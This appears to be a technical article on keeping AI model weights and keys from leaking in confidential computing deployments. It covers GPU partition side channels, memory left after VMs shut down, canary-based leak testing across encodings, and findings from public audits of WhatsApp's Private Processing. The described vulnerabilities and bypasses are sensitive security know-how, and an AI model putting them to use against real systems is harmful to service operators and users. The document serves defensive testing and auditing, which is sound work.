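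NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature (MIG) gives each user a hardware partition with its own share of memory. The NVIDIA driver sets up memory clearing separately for each partition. But *PAGE404* (2026) demonstrates a leak between partitions on systems that closely integrate a CPU and a GPU, and cites another attack, MIGraine, that worked even when the partitions belonged to separate virtual GPUs.

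These are side channels, in which an attacker infers a neighbour's activity from signs such as page faults. They are not evidence that weights remain in a partition after a job, but they are a good reason to rent the whole GPU when the weights are valuable.

### After a confidential VM is destroyed

When a confidential VM shuts down, it can leave data in the server's ordinary memory as well as on the GPU. The ordinary memory is easier to make safe because the VM's private pages are encrypted there. Those pages can stay in memory until the host reuses it, but once the processor discards the VM's temporary key, no one can decrypt them or any copies the host made earlier.

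The leftover pages are safe only if the processor discards the key completely, never gives it to another VM, and flushes its caches, which hold the guest's data in plaintext. Gu and colleagues describe the keys as unique and temporary but did not test what happens to them at shutdown, so the safety of the pages is inferred from the design.

The GPU's memory has no such protection, because the weights in it are plaintext. The driver inside the guest sends the scrubbing commands, so if the guest crashes or the host stops it suddenly, the driver can't send them, and up to 80 GB of weights may still be in the protected region. The firewall should continue to block the host, but only the reset would then remove the weights before the next tenant gets the GPU. The model owner has to trust that the reset works as NVIDIA's patents describe.

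In a normal shutdown, the owner doesn't have to rely on the reset to clear the weights. Before exiting, the server can fill its weight buffers with zeros, which takes well under a second because an H100 can write more than 1 TB per second to its own memory. The server should then exit, and the guest should stay on until the driver finishes scrubbing. If the GPU is in ordinary mode, the operator should also wait for the driver to finish clearing memory before assigning the GPU to another customer.

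## How can an operator test for these leaks?

An operator can run the real inference image with a dummy key and dummy weights, then search everything outside the guest for copies of them. Security teams call these planted values canaries. The test can find an accidental leak even if nobody has guessed which library or setting causes it. Ibrahim and colleagues used random markers in the same way to count leftover prompts in llama.cpp's memory.

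### Preparing the key and the weights

The model owner generates a random 32-byte canary key, encrypts dummy weights with it, and gives it the same release policy as the production key. The guest should run the production image and configuration, because a test build may write different logs. Using a new key for each run makes it possible to trace a copy of the key found later to the run that produced it.

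If the owner puts a short marker and a counter in every 4 KiB of the dummy weights, a single swapped page is enough to identify a leak and the part of the model it came from. A 140 GB model would hold about 34 million markers. Converting the weights to another precision changes their bytes, so the owner should run the same converter on the dummy weights beforehand and search for its output too.

The operator should first test the search by printing the canary to a container log and writing it to a volume the host can read. If the search misses either copy, finding no canary in later tests would not be evidence that nothing leaked.

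### Events to trigger

| Event | How to cause it | Where to look first |
|---|---|---|
| Normal start | Start the guest and send a few prompts | Container logs, traces, the cluster database, volumes |
| Failed decryption | Damage an encrypted weight file; in another run, supply a malformed key | Error messages, automatic error reports |
| Crash | Make the server fail during loading, and again while it answers requests | Crash dumps, crash-reporting services |
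| Memory pressure | Give the guest slightly less memory than loading requires | Swap, disk images |
| Restart | Restart the container, then the whole guest | Scratch volumes, model caches, rotated logs |
| Shutdown | Stop one guest normally and another abruptly | Disks, snapshots, memory on a GPU that the next job receives |

If a locked-down image has no way to crash the server on demand, the owner can build a variant that adds only a crash command and approve it only for the canary key. One of the crashes should corrupt the stack. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) explains that the system's crash reports omit stack frames the software can't identify, because these might contain user data after a buffer overrun.

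After each event, the operator should copy each disk and search the whole image for the canary, including free space, because a file listing omits deleted files. Compressed logs and dumps need to be decompressed first. If an outside company receives telemetry, the operator has to search that company's copy too. The search should run on a separate machine, because the search command contains the canary and the machine under test may log it.

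### Why a search for the raw bytes fails

Suppose the canary key begins with the six bytes 4f 9a 1c e0 73 b8, and the server logs it in hexadecimal. The log then contains the text "4f9a1ce073b8". A computer stores that text as 12 bytes, beginning 34 66 39 61, the codes for the characters 4, f, 9 and a. A search for the original six bytes finds nothing, although anyone who opens the log can read the key.

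Base64 is harder to search for because it turns each group of three bytes into four characters. The resulting text depends on how many other bytes come before the key in its first group:

| Form of the key | Text or bytes to search for |
|---|---|
| Raw | The bytes 4f 9a 1c e0 73 b8 |
| Hexadecimal | 4f9a1ce073b8 |
| Base64, key at the start of a group | T5oc4HO4 |
| Base64, after one other byte | +aHOBzu |
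| Base64, after two other bytes | Pmhzgc7 |

The last two rows leave out characters that also depend on neighbouring bytes. Some programs use a Base64 variant with a hyphen in place of the plus sign, and some write hexadecimal in capitals.

A search for the correct Base64 text can still miss a key if a line break splits that text. PEM, a common file format for cryptographic keys, wraps Base64 into lines, usually of 64 or 76 characters, as Bakos Lang and colleagues explain. In one common layout for a 32-byte elliptic-curve private key, the key starts after 48 characters, so a line break at 64 splits it after its first 16 characters.

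The operator can remove line breaks before searching, or search for 8-byte pieces of the key in each encoding. Pieces this short still produce almost no false alarms. In 10 TB of random data, the expected number of accidental matches for one raw 8-byte piece is:

10^13 ÷ 2^64 ≈ 0.0000005

The search should also cover the lists of decimal numbers that Go prints. Some encryption code stores its expanded key with the bytes of each four-byte word reversed, so the operator should also search dumps for that form.

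### What a clean result establishes

A clean search shows that this version, under these events, left no copy of the canary in the searched places and forms. That is useful evidence against common accidents such as a log line at start-up or a dump on an open volume. It says little about rare ones. If a timing fault put the key into 5 percent of crash dumps, 30 test crashes would still all come out clean about a fifth of the time:

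0.95^30 ≈ 21%

A search of the disk image can also miss a leak. If a host tricked the guest into using a disk key that the host already knew, as the LUKS2 flaws allowed, the search would find only ciphertext, which the host could still decrypt.

The test can't rule out deliberate theft either, because malicious code could detect the canary or wait until the test ends. An owner who doesn't trust the cloud operator shouldn't rely on the operator's report of a clean search, and should run the test on hardware the owner controls. The owner also needs to repeat the test for every release, since the Contrast leak came back after a fix.

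### Attestation checks and forbidden requests

Attestation can confirm many settings without a search, but it shows only that a setting has the approved value. The operator has to try the action that a setting forbids to find out whether the setting works.

| Setting | What the evidence shows | What to try, and the result to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Debug flag | Whether debugging is on | Start the guest with debugging on; the KMS refuses the key |
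| Agent policy | The policy the guest started with | Run exec, read the logs and replace the policy; the agent refuses each request |
| GPU mode | The mode, in the GPU's own report | Switch the GPU to CC-DevTools; the server loads no weights |
| Dump, swap and log-filter settings | That they match the approved image, if they are part of it | Trigger the events above; no canary leaves the guest |
| Variables and devices from the host | Nothing, unless the guest measures them | Add an unexpected variable, disk or network card; the guest ignores it or stops |

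Each test that expects a refusal needs a matching request that should succeed. Otherwise, the operator can't tell whether exec failed because the policy blocked it or because the connection was broken.

Trail of Bits recommends this kind of negative testing, in which testers supply malicious input or make a component misbehave, and says it could have caught many of the flaws it found in its audit of WhatsApp's Private Processing. In that system, a phone checks a signed proof that Meta has registered the server's software in an outside log. Bakos Lang and colleagues found that if the server left out the proof, the phone skipped the check and continued. A test that omitted the proof would have revealed this flaw, which tests with valid proofs would miss. Meta fixed it.

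An operator also needs to check some evidence against a second source. Trail of Bits found that WhatsApp accepted the firmware version stated in the attestation report without comparing it with AMD's signed certificate. An attacker who controlled old, vulnerable firmware could therefore have claimed to be running a patched version.

### The two audits of WhatsApp's Private Processing

Meta hired NCC Group and Trail of Bits to examine the system before launch. Their reports are among the most detailed public accounts of how a confidential AI service fails.

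| | NCC Group | Trail of Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | 115 person-days in the first half of 2025 | 12 engineer-weeks in February 2025, plus 5 days checking fixes |
| Method | Mainly source-code review, with some tests in development environments | Design, infrastructure and code review, with tests using modified hypervisors and disks |
| Logging inside the guest | Covered logs and metrics | Did not review the log filter |
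| Findings | 21: 3 medium, 14 low, 4 informational | 28: 8 high, 4 medium, 4 low, 12 informational |
| Outcome | 16 fixed, 1 not fixed, 4 accepted as risks | 16 resolved, 4 partly resolved, 8 unresolved |

The severity ratings differ partly because the two firms judge risk differently. Both reported the missing firmware-version check, which NCC Group rated low and Trail of Bits rated high. Both also reported that the host could supply unmeasured settings. NCC Group treated this as a low risk to network configuration, while Trail of Bits showed that the host could use environment variables to run its own code (TOB-WAPI-13).

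The NCC Group finding closest to a leaked weight key is "RA-TLS Key Stored in Cleartext Within the CVM". A CVM is a confidential VM, and RA-TLS is a form of TLS in which the server's certificate carries attestation evidence. A program in the guest generated the private key and certificate and wrote both to one PEM file without encrypting the key. An attacker who broke into the guest could copy the file and impersonate the service. Bakos Lang and colleagues rated the impact high but the overall risk low, because the attacker would first need access to the guest.

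NCC Group recommended a virtual TPM isolated from both the host and the guest, so that the guest's own software could use the key without reading it. Meta accepted the risk instead, arguing that the key was short-lived and existed only in memory. NCC Group also noted that the guest's whole storage area was encrypted.

The guest already replaced the key every five minutes, but each certificate was valid for a year, so a thief could have used a stolen key for up to a year. Meta cut the certificates' lifetime to 10 minutes and later tied each one to a random number from the client. These measures work for a connection key, but a stolen data key would still be usable.

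NCC Group also found two weaknesses in the log filter. Meta's rules required the filter to drop any line containing characters outside basic English text, but the code didn't. Developers could also mark a log line as safe with a tag, and the filter accepted that tag anywhere in the line, so a line marked "DEFINITELY_NOT_ALLOWED_TAG" would have passed if "ALLOWED_TAG" was an approved tag. Meta fixed both problems. The repaired filter would probably still export a key written in hexadecimal or Base64 if a developer tagged the message containing it, because those encodings use only basic characters.

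Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists a low-severity finding that the client could log sensitive data related to inference. The client is the app on the user's phone, so this data could leak even if nothing leaked from the confidential VM. The finding was apparently still open at the last review of fixes, because only one of the four low-severity findings had been resolved, and Hess and colleagues identify that one as a problem with file digests. An operator testing for weight leaks should likewise search both the server and the machines that encrypt and upload the model.

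### What other audits covered

NCC Group also reviewed Private AI Compute, Google's service for running AI requests from phones on protected servers. Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) describe the 100-person-day review in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*. The review's scope explicitly included crash-dump export and administrator access, but excluded the underlying platform, which is based on AMD SEV-SNP.

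Google's servers remove as much user data as possible from crash dumps, and access to the dumps has extra safeguards, such as approval by a second person. Anderson and colleagues note that their coverage of several components, including crash dumps, was limited. Their most notable findings concerned timing attacks, denial of service and the connection protocol, not leaked memory.

NCC Group reviewed Google's Confidential Space for inadequate logging and other weaknesses, and found no vulnerabilities in the components it covered. That review relied on documents such as data-flow diagrams and design specifications. The later assessment by Pey and colleagues, in 2025, consisted mainly of tests on a running production system, according to NCC Group's *Public Report*.

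NCC Group (2024) reviewed Google's encrypted cloud disks, focusing on keys instead of user data. The reviewers followed the data-encryption keys as a disk was created, attached, read and written. They used design documents and did not examine source code. They do not list crashes or shutdown among the operations reviewed.

| Audit | Crash dumps | Swap | Data left in memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp, NCC Group | Among the aims of the code review; no separate finding | No finding | Recommended clearing memory when the kernel allocates and frees it |
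| WhatsApp, Trail of Bits | No finding | No finding | No finding |
| Private AI Compute | In scope | Not listed in the scope | Not listed in the scope |

The memory-clearing advice in the first row was part of a long list of kernel settings. Meta adopted the list except for settings that would slow the system substantially and add little security. Bakos Lang and colleagues don't specify which settings Meta left out, so readers can't tell from the audit whether the guest clears freed memory. When an audit lists no finding on a topic, the auditors may have found no problem or may not have looked.

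### When the weights are the asset

Private Processing and Private AI Compute are designed mainly to protect users' data from the company that runs the service. That company also supplies the model, so hiding the weights from the host is not the main goal. Bakos Lang and colleagues report that WhatsApp's summaries came from Llama 3 8B, whose weights anyone can download. A second model that checked the summaries was private to Meta.

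Meta says the host passes packages to the guest through a shared folder. The guest checks their hashes before using them, which protects users from an altered model but doesn't hide the weights from the host.

A tester can look for leaked messages by putting a canary in a prompt after the server has started, but a canary for leaked weights has to be in place before the first key release, because the server handles the data key during start-up. In a system with an unfiltered setup phase, such as Meta's, the setup logs may be the most important to search.

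An auditor's conclusion that a service is "stateless" may not cover the model weights or their key. WhatsApp, for example, uses the term to mean that the service keeps no user data after answering a request. A crash-dump cleaner built to remove messages might still leave the weights and their key in the dump. A model owner commissioning an audit should name the data key and the weights as assets to protect, and ask for tests of start-up, crashes, swap and shutdown.
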